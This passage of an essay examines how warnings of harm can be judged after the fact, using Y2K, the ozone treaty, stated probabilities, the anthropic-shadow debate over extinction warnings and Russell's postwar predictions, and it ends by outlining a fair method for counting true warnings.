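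## Warnings that were heeded, half right or not yet due

Maynard asked how anyone could tell that a precaution had been needless. It can be just as hard to tell that one was useful. If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse and the council strengthens it, the bridge stays up, as it would have if the engineer had been wrong. Someone who counts a warning as correct only when the harm occurs will record this one as a false alarm. Judging it properly requires evidence of what would have happened if the council had not acted.

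### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers often saved space by storing years as two digits. A computer that took "00" to mean 1900 might miscalculate a pension or stop working, and by the late 1990s many people feared that microchips in lifts, aircraft and power stations had the same fault. According to Slate, estimates of worldwide spending on preparations range from about 300 to 500 billion dollars.

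*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, mentions hundreds of Y2K faults, including late Medicare payments and double billing by some credit card companies, but none that caused serious disruption. The committee judged that the estimated $100 billion spent on the problem in the United States had been necessary.

Quiggin (2005), an economist who had publicly doubted the danger in 1999, argues instead in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent on preparations was wasted, because countries, small firms and schools that had prepared little also had few problems.

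This comparison is useful because officials had said beforehand which countries would suffer. In September 1999 the same Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing nations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Italy's official Y2K body had first met only that February. In November a British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and other countries for five weeks around the New Year. None of these countries had a serious breakdown.

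The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which helped governments coordinate their preparations, compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each. Adjusted spending ranged from 318 dollars in Sweden to 2 dollars in Bulgaria, yet the Center had seen no significant differences in outcomes between countries that started early and those that started late. The Center was defending the spending, so it had no motive to exaggerate the lack of difference.

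Small American firms had a similar experience. The Los Angeles Times' *Don't Wait for Y2K to Get You* reported that the National Federation of Independent Business had given a worst case of 330,000 business failures. But *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble* (Hoover, 2000) found that most of the estimated 1.5 million small businesses that had not prepared seemed to have escaped problems. Neither the Federation nor the government's Small Business Administration received any panicked calls on the first working day of 2000.

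Defenders of the spending have several replies:

- Late starters paid less for the same work. In 1996 repairs cost one or two dollars per line of program code, but better tools later cut this to a few cents. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria therefore exaggerates the difference in what they did.
- Some low figures are misleading. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* cites the consultancy Gartner's objection that the £1.6 million which Italy's government had supposedly spent covered only the running costs of its coordination effort.
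- Many organisations abroad turned their computers' clocks back or switched to manual work, which postponed the problem or got round it.
- Some countries kept quiet. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to the Center, although reliable news services had reported many incidents in them.
- Small firms were less exposed. In a survey described in BankersOnline's *Small Businesses Are Y2K Vulnerable*, nine out of ten said their most critical software was less than two years old.

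Quiggin answers that computers were widely used in Italy, and that if old programs were the danger, countries with the oldest equipment should have suffered most. He adds that if late starters could safely copy the work of others, Australia could have waited too. That may be true of Australia, but some countries had to do the work first for others to copy it.

The comparison between countries is therefore evidence against the larger fears, but it does not show how much of the work was needed. The evidence about microchips is clearer. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. After tests in the last months of 1999, the estimate was 0.001 percent. For a factory with 10,000 chips, the first estimate meant 200 to 300 failures, and the second meant about a one in ten chance of a single failure. Repairs are unlikely to explain the drop, because engineers could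 rarely fix such a chip without replacing the device.

Evidence from large computer systems suggests the opposite. When the economist Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years later in a blog post, *Y2K*, a software engineer replied that his team had found faults that would have affected a company providing pathology services for millions of patients in Queensland. Blood samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so even a short failure could have done harm. This is one person's recollection, but Quiggin accepts that critical systems that relied on correct dates needed repair.

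The warning about the year 2000 was therefore several warnings. The one about critical systems in large organisations was probably true and heeded, while those about microchips and most small firms were false. Nobody can say what share of the money was well spent, because no government seriously evaluated the spending. Another reader told Quiggin that large organisations had rolled the dates forward in test copies of their payment systems. If a government had collected the results of such tests on unrepaired copies, it could have counted the failures that repairs prevented.

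### A simulated world without the ozone treaty

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to restrict these chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Because there was no second Earth without those restrictions to compare with ours, researchers had to simulate one on a computer to find out what the treaty had prevented.

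Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) used a model in which chemistry, winds and solar radiation affect one another in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*. They assumed that without regulation, production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown by 3 percent a year. In this simulation, the world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, summer levels of skin-burning radiation at northern middle latitudes had more than doubled. NASA's *What Would have Happened to the Ozone Layer* shows this "world avoided" next to a projection of the real one.

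The assumption about growth is the easiest to question, because people would surely have cut back on CFCs at some point as sunburn and crop damage increased, even without a treaty. The simulation shows how much harm would have followed if everyone had kept ignoring the warning, which is not quite a forecast of history without the Montreal Protocol.

But the evidence for the warning does not depend on that assumption. Laboratory measurements and atmospheric observations have confirmed that CFCs destroy ozone, and scientists found the Antarctic ozone hole before the treaty existed. Slower growth in production would have delayed the damage without changing the chemistry. The ozone warning therefore reasonably counts as vindicated, even though the worst of the predicted harm never arrived.

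### When "it was prevented" is only an excuse

Accepting heeded warnings as correct is a problem because anyone can claim that theirs prevented a disaster. Villagers who beat drums during an eclipse to frighten off a demon can credit the drums every time, since the sun always comes back. Quiggin noticed that advocates of full repair before 2000 were in a similarly safe position. If nothing went wrong, they could credit the repairs, while a person who had advised waiting would take the blame for any failure. People who dismiss warnings can likewise say of any successful precaution that nothing would have happened anyway.

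Researchers can check both excuses against evidence. The simplest evidence comes from people who faced the same danger and did nothing. The sun also comes back after an eclipse over villages without drums, which shows that no demon had to be driven away. Where no such comparison exists, as with ozone, researchers can test separately whether the supposed cause produces the harm, and look for damage that began before anyone acted. They can also test whether the precaution works. Programmers, for example, could run repaired and unrepaired copies of the same system.

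A warning is much easier to judge if the person giving it says beforehand what will happen to those who ignore it. The Senate committee came close when it named countries in September 1999. After these predictions failed, it offered several plausible explanations, including late repairs and the influence of multinational companies. They would be more convincing if the committee had said in September that these factors could protect a country.

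If none of this evidence is available, nobody knows whether the warning was right. The possibility that people prevented the harm by acting on it is a reason not to count it as a false alarm, but not enough to count it as vindicated.

### Half-right warnings

A half-right warning correctly predicts a change but wrongly predicts that the change will cause ruin. The year 2000 problem is also an example of this, since some computers did misread the date. But The Irish Times' *Few symptoms of doom but it's too early for the all-clear* describes predictions of much greater harm. The consultant Peter de Jager had warned of potential economic collapse and nuclear disaster, and the Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni had expected a recession as large as the one in 1974.

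Predicting a change and predicting the ruin it will cause often require different expertise. A programmer can tell what a payroll system will do with "00", but whether thousands of such errors will cause a recession depends on how quickly staff can correct or work around them. In surveys taken before the year 2000, over 70 percent of American companies said they had already had date-related faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Someone who correctly predicted the faults has shown that they understand computers, but not necessarily that they can predict a recession.

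It also matters which of the two steps was in doubt. Suppose a warner thinks a change is 90 percent likely and would bring a 10 percent chance of ruin. The overall chance of ruin is then 9 percent, and it rises only to 10 percent when the change arrives. If the change had been 20 percent likely, with a 50 percent chance of ruin to follow, its arrival would raise the chance of ruin from 10 percent to 50. The first half of a prediction is therefore usually weak evidence for the second if everyone had expected the first half.

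A warning should be scored on whether the serious harm it predicted occurred. This requires a threshold for how serious the harm must be, because some harm nearly always follows a large change. *The Doomers Were Right* includes a small example, the lost habit of reciting poetry. Yardeni set a useful threshold in March 1998, when he wrote of a severe global recession that could last at least twelve months and cut American output by at least 4 percent. If he had warned only of "economic trouble after the millennium", somebody could have counted the mild American recession of 2001 as proof that he was right.

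### The doctor and the rising dose

Some warnings cannot be scored because their deadline has not passed, and others because they have no deadline. On the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Scott Alexander uses an example to defend people who give undated warnings. A patient wants to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. The doctor objects that nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor advises against going any higher, but the patient takes 250 and then 500 milligrams and is fine both times. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud who has been wrong three times, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

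Alexander concludes that if something is going to happen eventually, a warning that it may happen now has not failed just because it doesn't happen yet. He is right that the doctor said nothing false, since each time the doctor said only that the next dose might be dangerous, which fairly described what anyone knew.

But the story is persuasive partly because of its ending, which Alexander chose. The same three warnings could have come before forty years of safe use at 1,000 milligrams. The doctor could also be certain that a fatal dose existed, because almost anything is poisonous in a large enough quantity. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that Alexander applies the example to some disputes, including the one over AI, in which people disagree about whether the danger exists.

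Another reader asked how many doses the patient would have to survive before the doctor should admit that the drug was harmless. If no number would be enough, the warning cannot be proved wrong, so it should not get credit for coming true. A third reader compared undated warnings about highly advanced AI to the biblical saying that no man knows the day or the hour.

Alexander replied with the example of Fidel Castro. Someone who predicted each year that the ageing Cuban leader might die was not refuted when Castro survived. Even if Castro had lived to 110, that would hardly have been evidence that he was immortal, though at 150 it would have been reasonable to consider the possibility. The example works because everyone knows roughly how long people live. The reader who had raised the question about the drug pointed out that there are no comparable figures for new drugs or for AI.

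The doctor can supply one by stating some probabilities in advance. One commenter gave the example of someone who is 99 percent sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. After 500 days without the event, they should still be 98 percent sure, after 900 days 91 percent, and after 990 days only about 50 percent. If the event still hasn't happened by the evening of the last day, they have to admit they were wrong.

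The same method works for the drug. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 5 percent chance that 100 milligrams will kill the patient, a 10 percent chance that the fatal dose is between 100 and 250, a 15 percent chance that it is between 250 and 500, and a 30 percent chance that it is between 500 and 1,000. That leaves a 40 percent chance that even 1,000 milligrams is safe.

| Next dose | Chance that this dose kills, if the patient survived the earlier ones | Chance that the patient dies by 1,000 mg |
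|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 5% | 60% |
| 250 mg | 11% | 58% |
| 500 mg | 18% | 53% |
| 1,000 mg | 43% | 43% |

The doctor and the patient are each partly right. Each dose the patient survives is a reason to worry less about the whole plan, and the last column falls from 60 to 43 percent. But each dose is more dangerous than the one before, so a patient who feels safer about the next dose after each success is mistaken.

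The three quiet outcomes should damage the doctor's reputation only slightly. The doctor gave the patient a 70 percent chance of surviving 500 milligrams, and a colleague who had put it at 99 percent did better by a factor of only 1.4. If the doctor had instead said that each dose had a 60 percent chance of killing the patient, that forecast would have implied about a 6 percent chance of surviving all three. The colleague would then have done better by a factor of 15, and the patient's distrust would be justified.

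Another reader noted that, for AI, it is not obvious what corresponds to the dose. It could be time, the computing power used in training, or the amount of training data. A warner would have to choose one before stating any probabilities, and could then be held to those probabilities.

### Scoring a stated probability

Someone who gives a 10 percent chance of harm expects that no harm will occur, so one harmless outcome does not refute the warning. If the 10 percent estimate is right in each of a series of unrelated cases, the chance that all of them end harmlessly falls below 5 percent only once there are 29 cases. If a person gives 40 such warnings and four come true, their probabilities were accurate, although a newspaper could truthfully report that 90 percent of the warnings came to nothing.

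A single outcome can help us compare two forecasts that gave different probabilities. In March 1998 Yardeni put the odds of the severe recession he was warning about at 60 percent, and admitted that there was nothing scientific about the number. No such recession came. His figure implied a 40 percent chance of that, while a forecast of 5 percent would have implied a 95 percent chance, so the outcome favours the lower forecast by a factor of 2.4. This is modest evidence against Yardeni's forecast, and we can measure it only because he gave a number.

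Forecasters often score a longer record by squared error. They square the difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), then average the results. A lower score is better. The table shows the scores of four people who each judge the same 100 possible harms, ten of which occur.

| Probability given every time | Average squared error |
|---|---|
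| 0% (dismisses everything) | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% (certain of every harm) | 0.90 |

The person who says 10 percent has the best score, but only narrowly beats the person who dismisses every warning. Squared error is therefore a poor guide to whose advice to follow when harms are rare and severe, because a cheap precaution can be worth taking even if most of the warnings behind it are false alarms. One of Quiggin's readers asked whether a dyke is wasted effort if no storm has yet tested it. The answer depends on how likely such a storm was when people built the dyke.

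Stated probabilities can also help with heeded warnings. A warner can give one probability of harm if people act and another if they don't. Usually only one of the two can be tested. In the year 2000 case, outcomes in the unprepared countries and firms would have tested the second.

### Putting bounds on the share of true warnings

Some warnings will remain unclassifiable however carefully people examine them. A counter can still avoid guessing by working out the lowest and highest shares that the evidence allows. If there are N warnings, of which T are clearly true and U are unclassifiable, the lowest possible share of true warnings comes from assuming that all the unclassifiable ones were false, and the highest from assuming that they were all true. The share therefore lies between

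T/N and (T + U)/N

If 20 of 100 warnings are clearly true, 40 are clearly false and 40 are unclassifiable, the share of true warnings is between 20 and 60 percent. Dropping the unclassifiable warnings gives a single figure, 20 out of 60 or 33 percent, but assumes that they are true as often as the rest. Heeded warnings may well be true more often, since people had some reason to act on them.

Real counts can have ranges just as wide. If regulatory action is the test of truth, the share of true warnings among the 603 drug-safety signals that the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019 is somewhere between 53 and 85 percent, because the agency had not resolved 190 of them. Similarly, 32 of the 88 alleged false positives in regulation could not be classified. Collecting more cases does not narrow the range if the same proportion of the new ones cannot be classified. Only better evidence about individual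 warnings, or a clearer rule for scoring them, will narrow it.

Suppose the 40 unclassifiable warnings consist of 15 that people heeded, 15 that were half right and 10 with no date. Researchers then find enough evidence to settle 11 of the heeded warnings, judging six true and five false.

| Treatment of the 40 unclassifiable warnings | Clearly true | Still unclassifiable | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
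| Leave them all open | 20 | 40 | 20–60% |
| Settle 11 heeded warnings | 26 | 29 | 26–55% |
| Also count the half-right warnings as false | 26 | 14 | 26–40% |
| Count the half-right warnings as true instead | 41 | 14 | 41–55% |

The last two ranges do not overlap, so two people could agree about what happened after each of the 100 warnings, leave the same 14 open, and still disagree about whether the share of true warnings is above or below 40.5 percent. To settle that, they would have to agree on how much harm a warning must predict correctly to count as true, preferably before they see which answer the rule produces.

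## Why warnings of human extinction are a special case

If a warning of human extinction is correct, nobody will be left to score it. Warnings about asbestos or tornadoes are different because some people survive to learn the outcome.

A prediction of human extinction can come true only once. *Memetic Judo #1* gives this as one reason why a common argument is weak, namely that any new prediction of extinction is probably wrong because people have made such predictions for centuries and none has been correct. A long run of failures before a first success is not unusual. As someone mentions in the discussion, everyone who claimed to have proved Fermat's last theorem was wrong until Andrew Wiles.

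Survivors will always find that predictions of extinction have failed, however great the danger was. This is called the observer-selection objection. Suppose that prophets on 1,000 planets each predict extinction within a century, and that they are right on 900 of them. People on the other 100 planets will look back and see only failed prophecies, just as they would if the prophets had been wrong on all 1,000.

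One blogger used this objection against a sceptic who had compared the fear of AI to religious prophecy, and concluded that, for all anyone knows, doomsday preachers may be good at predicting doom. An unconvinced commenter offered an analogy in which someone tosses a coin of unknown bias hundreds of times, and after each head there is some chance that they paint a blue tile red. People whose tile is still blue will have seen fewer heads, on average, than the coin's bias would suggest, but they should still estimate the bias by counting the heads and ignoring the tile.

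The blogger replied that people can see a red tile but cannot observe their own extinction. It is as if an assassin killed everyone who was about to get more heads than average. The commenter agreed that the cases differ but did not see why that should change the estimate. Philosophers and risk researchers also disagree about this.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) expresses the objection mathematically. P is the probability that a catastrophe such as a supervolcanic eruption occurs in a given period, and Q is the probability that humanity survives it. In the paper's example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1.

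Applied to 1,000 planets, these figures mean that 500 have an eruption and 500 do not. People survive on only 50 of the planets with an eruption, so 550 planets still have inhabitants. Among these, the share with an eruption in their past is 50 out of 550, or about 9 percent, although the true probability was 50 percent. In general the share is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Dividing P by this share gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter, which is 5.5 in the example. They take this to mean that the true probability is 5.5 times the estimate people would make from their own past. The parameter grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that people should have "no confidence" in history-based estimates of the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone.

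The "anthropic shadow" is the part of possible history that nobody could observe because it would have left no observers. For example, geologists will never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, however common such asteroids are. Ćirković and colleagues think the shadow affects estimates for hazards, such as supervolcanoes, that could have destroyed our ancestors and that scientists know mainly from traces on Earth. It matters less where there is other evidence. For instance, astronomers can estimate how often stars collide with planets by studying the stars near the Sun, without relying on the Earth's survival.

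Some people feared that a particle accelerator might set off a collapse of the vacuum that would destroy the planet. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions for about 4.5 billion years, and the Earth and Moon have survived. Ćirković and colleagues apply the same reasoning to this reply and say it should not reassure us, because we could not have observed the Earth's destruction.

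### Why survival can still be evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) agrees that survivors tend to have had fewer eruptions than the true probability would suggest. But survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, because people are more likely to survive on a planet with few of them. He argues that the two effects cancel out, so people can still use the frequency they observe to estimate the probability.

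An example with two kinds of planet shows how this works. Dangerous planets have a 50 percent chance of an eruption in each period, and safer planets have a 1 in 11 chance (about 9 percent). On both kinds, humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. The table shows what happens to a million planets of each kind over eleven periods.

| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
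| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited after 11 periods | 1,393 | 391,000 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one eruption in the past | 537 | 38,600 |
| Share of inhabited planets with exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |

An inhabitant might find traces of exactly one eruption. The last row shows the anthropic shadow, since this record is about four times as common among survivors on dangerous planets. But there are about 280 times as many safer inhabited planets, so the odds are 72 to 1 that the inhabitant lives on a safer one. Someone who tossed a coin eleven times and got one head would calculate the same odds that its chance of heads was 1 in 11, if the only other possibility was 50 percent.

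Eruptions kill more often on planets that have more of them. But if the blogger's assassin kills everyone who gets more heads than their own coin would produce on average, about half the players die whatever the coin's bias. A player therefore learns nothing about the coin from surviving, so nothing offsets the missing heads and the player should raise their estimate of the coin's chance of heads.

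Ćirković and colleagues' own model for a series of disasters supports Thomas here. They let α be the chance of a disaster on each of N occasions and β the chance that a disaster is lethal. The probability that a planet has k disasters and still has observers is then proportional to

α<sup>k</sup> (1 − α)<sup>N−k</sup> (1 − β)<sup>k</sup>

This is largest when α equals k/N, the frequency the observers have seen. If they have survived two disasters in four periods, the best-supported chance of a disaster is 50 percent, with no upward correction.

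Thomas also compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, who lives on Mars and would have survived any eruption here. Jill can treat the absence of fatal eruptions in the Earth's history as evidence that they are rare. Jack knows the same history, and the only difference is that he could not have learned of a fatal eruption. Thomas argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on the evidence they might have had.

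Many people doubt this because of survivorship bias, but whether that bias applies depends on how the survivors were chosen. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. That none of them has died of a heart attack is weak evidence for the diet, because the researcher could have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for it.

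Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) had already reached a similar conclusion using a Russian roulette example. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were no evidence about which gun they had, the player would have no reason to keep it for a second round. But keeping the gun gives about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while switching gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because a player who switches is certain to use the dangerous gun once. Jonas Moss, who had argued in the discussion that survival was no evidence, later withdrew his objections.

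Another critic, Will Howard, changed his mind after running a simulation. In the discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper, he described a game in which players repeatedly draw a ball from a jar and die if it is red. After many rounds, the survivors must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 percent chance of death. Howard thought ordinary reasoning would mislead them, since everyone who reached the choice would have seen no red balls. He then simulated the game and found that ordinary reasoning gave the best strategy, because most of the players who got that far had jars with few red balls.

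### Where the disagreement remains

The table of planets assumed that both kinds exist. Suppose instead that all planets face the same risk, and nobody knows whether it is high or low. With enough planets, some will have survivors either way, so it is less surprising that somebody survived. Crisford found that the shadow can return in this case, but only if people limit the comparison to observers at the same point in their planet's history. He considers that choice arbitrary. "The same point" could mean the same time since the planet formed, since life began or since somebody first used language.

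In the discussion of Rose's post, Trammell and Lukas Finnveden worked out how much the choice of assumption matters. In their example, a planet's risk of extinction after the first period is equally likely to be 50 or 10 percent, and an inhabitant finds that the planet has reached the second period. A full anthropic shadow would leave the probability of the higher risk at 50 percent. Trammell calculated that it falls to 36 percent under both the self-sampling assumption, which treats a person as a random draw from everyone who actually exists, and the self-indication assumption, which also gives more weight to possible worlds with more people. When Finnveden added a second planet with the same risk, the probability rose to 39 percent under the self-sampling assumption and stayed at 36 percent under the self-indication assumption.

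Both rules have critics. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether people should treat the existence of life as evidence or take it for granted. Someone who takes their own existence for granted can still defend the shadow, but would then have to explain why the roulette player should not switch guns.

The choice of method sometimes makes little practical difference. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to estimate the frequency of cosmic catastrophes from the Earth's late formation, without relying on its survival. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could stop them from forming. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that catastrophes are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas calculates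 that counting the time survived gives a limit of about 4.5 billion years. Both limits are far longer than any period people plan for.

### How much reassurance survival gives

Even if Thomas is right, the failed prophecies themselves provide little reassurance. Once people know that humanity survived a certain year, the number of prophets who predicted extinction that year, whether five or 500, makes no difference to their estimate of the danger in that year. The evidence is how long humanity has survived while facing the danger, and for new dangers that time is short.

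Humans have survived natural hazards for 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated in 2019 that this is a million times more likely if the annual risk of extinction from such hazards is 1 in 100 million than if it is about 1 in 14,000. They worried that observer selection might distort this result, but Thomas argues that it does not. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years, and a new technology may have existed for only five. The table shows the chance of surviving each period at three constant levels of annual risk.

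| Annual risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 5 years | Chance of surviving 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 95% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 92% |

Surviving 81 years is strong evidence against an annual risk of 10 percent. But it favours an annual risk of 0.1 percent over 1 percent by a factor of only about two, and 1 percent a year would be alarming. Five years of survival hardly distinguishes between the two lower figures. The table also assumes that the risk stays the same, which is doubtful for a technology that is becoming more powerful. A sceptic who cites centuries of failed prophecies is therefore judging a new danger by the record of old ones, which would be a mistake even if there were no anthropic shadow.

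### Catastrophes that leave witnesses

The observer-selection objection does not apply to predictions of disasters that most people would survive. If a famine killed a tenth of humanity, the other nine-tenths could record that the prediction had come true. Someone who warned of mass starvation by 1985 therefore cannot explain the failure by saying that nobody would have been alive to record a success. The same is true of the climate predictions that Rode and Fischbeck counted, to the extent that they concerned floods or famines that most people would survive.

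Survivors can also observe near misses. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Such an event is evidence both that these eruptions happen and that people can survive them. In the formula for a series of disasters, surviving two favours a 10 percent chance that each is lethal over a 90 percent chance by 81 to 1.

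If a hazard had often come close to destroying humanity, there should be signs of many near misses, unless it almost never leaves survivors. Researchers can therefore test a warning of extinction before it happens by searching for near misses. This method doesn't work for a warning about the collapse of the vacuum, because the collapse would leave no survivors.

Near misses are harder to interpret when the danger depends on human decisions. In *The Last Essay*, the British philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner Bertrand Russell discussed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He thought both sides had been willing to fight and that the world survived because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev lost his nerve at the last moment. "Can we count on this always happening?" he asked. The crisis is evidence of great danger if Khrushchev nearly chose war, but evidence that leaders avoid wars they cannot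 win if he was always likely to back down. Anyone counting near misses has to judge how near each one was, and knowing the outcome can affect that judgment too.

### Russell's three futures

Russell had also made a prediction that survivors can check. According to The Japan Times (2016), he wrote in his essay "The Future of Mankind" that before the end of the twentieth century, either human life would end, humanity would return to barbarism, or a single government would unite the world. The essay is about a decade older than his book *Has man a future?* (1961), though online discussions sometimes date its argument to 1961. UnHerd judges the essay against the fears of 1950.

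Russell predicted human extinction, barbarism or a world government by the end of the century, and none of them happened. In a forum debate about AI, one participant cited his essay as a persuasive argument about extinction that turned out to be wrong. Another objected that the example was weaker than it looked, because if Russell had been right, there might be nobody left to discuss him. A third replied that people survive in two of the three futures. Even if barbarism would have destroyed every copy of the essay, Russell's prediction implies that anyone who can still read it should be living under a world government, and nobody is. The second participant accepted this but thought that some bias remained.

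They were both right, but about different claims. Russell said there were only three possibilities, apart from something quite unforeseeable. A single surviving reader in a world that fits none of them can refute that claim. The bias affects the weaker claim that one of the three futures was likely. Suppose the true chances in 1950 were as follows.

| Future by 2000 | Chance | Would anyone still read Russell? |
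|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 40% | No |
| Barbarism | 20% | Perhaps not |
| World government | 20% | Yes |
| None of these | 20% | Yes |

There would then have been an 80 percent chance that one of Russell's three futures came true. But among the futures with survivors, he would have been right only 67 percent of the time. If barbarism also left no readers, he would have been right in only 50 percent of the futures with readers. Someone who judged arguments like his by how often surviving readers found them correct would underestimate how reliable they are.

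UnHerd suggests several reasons why Russell was wrong. For instance, a war certain to destroy both sides is not very tempting. Fewer countries acquired nuclear weapons than people had feared, because a country needs an arsenal and the means to launch it, not just one bomb. These reasons explain how the world could avoid war without a world government, which Russell had not thought possible, but they don't show that the risk of war was small.

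His prediction could fail so clearly because he listed the alternatives in advance and gave a deadline. People who warn of extinction can make their arguments testable in the same way, by saying what the world will look like by a certain date if humanity survives.

### From smaller harms to extinction

Since nobody can observe a warning of extinction coming true, some people look instead to warnings of smaller harms that did. *Memetic Judo #1* supports this with an argument it credits to Connor Leahy, who compares technologies by their "blast radius". A sword can do more damage than a club, and gunpowder more than a sword. An explosion in a TNT factory can destroy a city block, and a nuclear arsenal can destroy many cities. If the largest possible accident keeps growing, it should eventually include the whole Earth.

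This is a reasonable argument against treating the worst disaster so far as an upper limit. But it concerns the most damage a technology could do, not how often such damage occurs. A commenter replied by citing a different historical pattern, the tendency of new machines to break down, especially early prototypes run at full power. The commenter thought an AI could still destroy humanity but asked how anyone could be 90 percent sure that it would.

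Scientists who study asteroids use small impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones. Ćirković and colleagues note that extrapolating from smaller craters, and comparing the result with craters on other planets and moons, could reduce the bias in the Earth's record. This makes sense because small and large asteroids strike in the same way. Ćirković and colleagues add that the size at which to start extrapolating is unclear, because nobody knows how large an impact would have prevented humans from evolving.

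How much a correct warning about a smaller technological disaster supports a warning of extinction depends on which steps the two harms share. Suppose a scientist warns that viruses will escape from a certain type of laboratory, and a mild one does. This is good evidence that a deadlier virus could escape too, because the same doors and filters would have to contain it, but almost no evidence that the deadlier virus could then kill everyone, including people on remote islands and those who are naturally immune. When a smaller disaster strikes, people elsewhere can send help, close their borders and learn from what went wrong. Someone who warns of extinction also has to explain why none of that would be enough, and no number of correct warnings about smaller disasters can show this.

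## What a full count would require

Every count of warnings so far has had at least one serious gap. Mazur got his list from someone who already knew some of the outcomes, and critics of regulation supplied all 88 alleged false positives. A fair count is possible in principle, and most of the methods it needs are routine in medicine and statistics.

### Building the list

Suppose researchers want to know what share of the warnings about consumer products published between 1950 and 1980 proved true. They need a sampling frame, a complete list of cases that they draw up before looking at any outcomes. They could go through three newspapers, three medical journals and the records of parliamentary hearings, and note every claim that a product will or may cause serious harm.

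Searching for "danger" and "hazard" will turn up true and false warnings alike, while searching for "thalidomide" will turn up warnings about a product that later became notorious. Including the journals brings in warnings that the newspapers ignored, and stopping at 1980 leaves more than forty years for evidence to appear. The result will apply only to warnings of this kind, not to warnings on social media, for example.

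The researchers also need a rule for what counts as one warning. Suppose they find warnings about only three products, and nobody warned about more than one of them.

| Product | Was the harm real? | Published claims | People who made them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 70 | 8 |
| B | No | 20 | 20 |
| C | No | 10 | 4 |

The share of true warnings is 70 percent when counted by claim, 25 percent by person, and 33 percent by product. Counting claims suits a newspaper reader who wants to know how often such headlines are right. But the 70 claims about product A were all correct for the same reason, so they amount to one test, much like the 48 failed predictions of climate apocalypse. The best unit for most purposes is probably a hazard paired with a specific harm, which would keep asbestos in factories separate from asbestos in hair dryers.

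If the list is too long to investigate in full, the researchers should have a computer pick cases at random and investigate every one, however dull or difficult. When about half of all warnings are true, a sample of 100 estimates the share of true warnings to within about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within about 5. Random samples work less well when true warnings are rare. If only 2 percent are true, a sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance of containing none.

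### Judging the outcomes

Before looking up what happened, the researchers should write down how much harm a warning must have predicted correctly to count as true, by what date, and on what evidence. For example, they might count a warning about a product as true if a national or international scientific body had concluded by 2020 that the product caused death or lasting illness in ordinary use. The rules should also cover warnings that people heeded and warnings that were half right. If the researchers publish the rules in advance, readers can check whether the rules changed later. Warnings that the rules cannot settle stay in the total, which makes the result a range.

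The judges should not know what the count is meant to support. One group could copy out each warning without the name of the person who gave it, and a second group could then judge whether the product caused the harm described. The organisers could also include harms that nobody had warned of, so that the judges could not assume there was a warning behind every case. A judge could still recognise a case such as DDT, so it helps to have two people judge each case separately and to publish how often they disagreed.

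No list of warnings will contain the harms that nobody warned about. To find them, researchers have to start from a list of real harms, such as products that caused deaths, draw some at random and look for earlier warnings. They should search the same sources for the same number of hours in each case. Otherwise they will search hardest for warnings of the most famous disasters, and anyone who searches long enough will probably find somebody who said something similar.

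### A random sample of 2,878 risks

The closest existing model for such a count comes from a dispute over whether European or American governments are more cautious about risks. The political scientist David Vogel argued that American rules were stricter until the 1980s and that European rules had become stricter since about 1990. Other scholars disagreed, citing case studies of their own. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues attributed the disagreement to how scholars had chosen their cases, and drew their own at random in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005).

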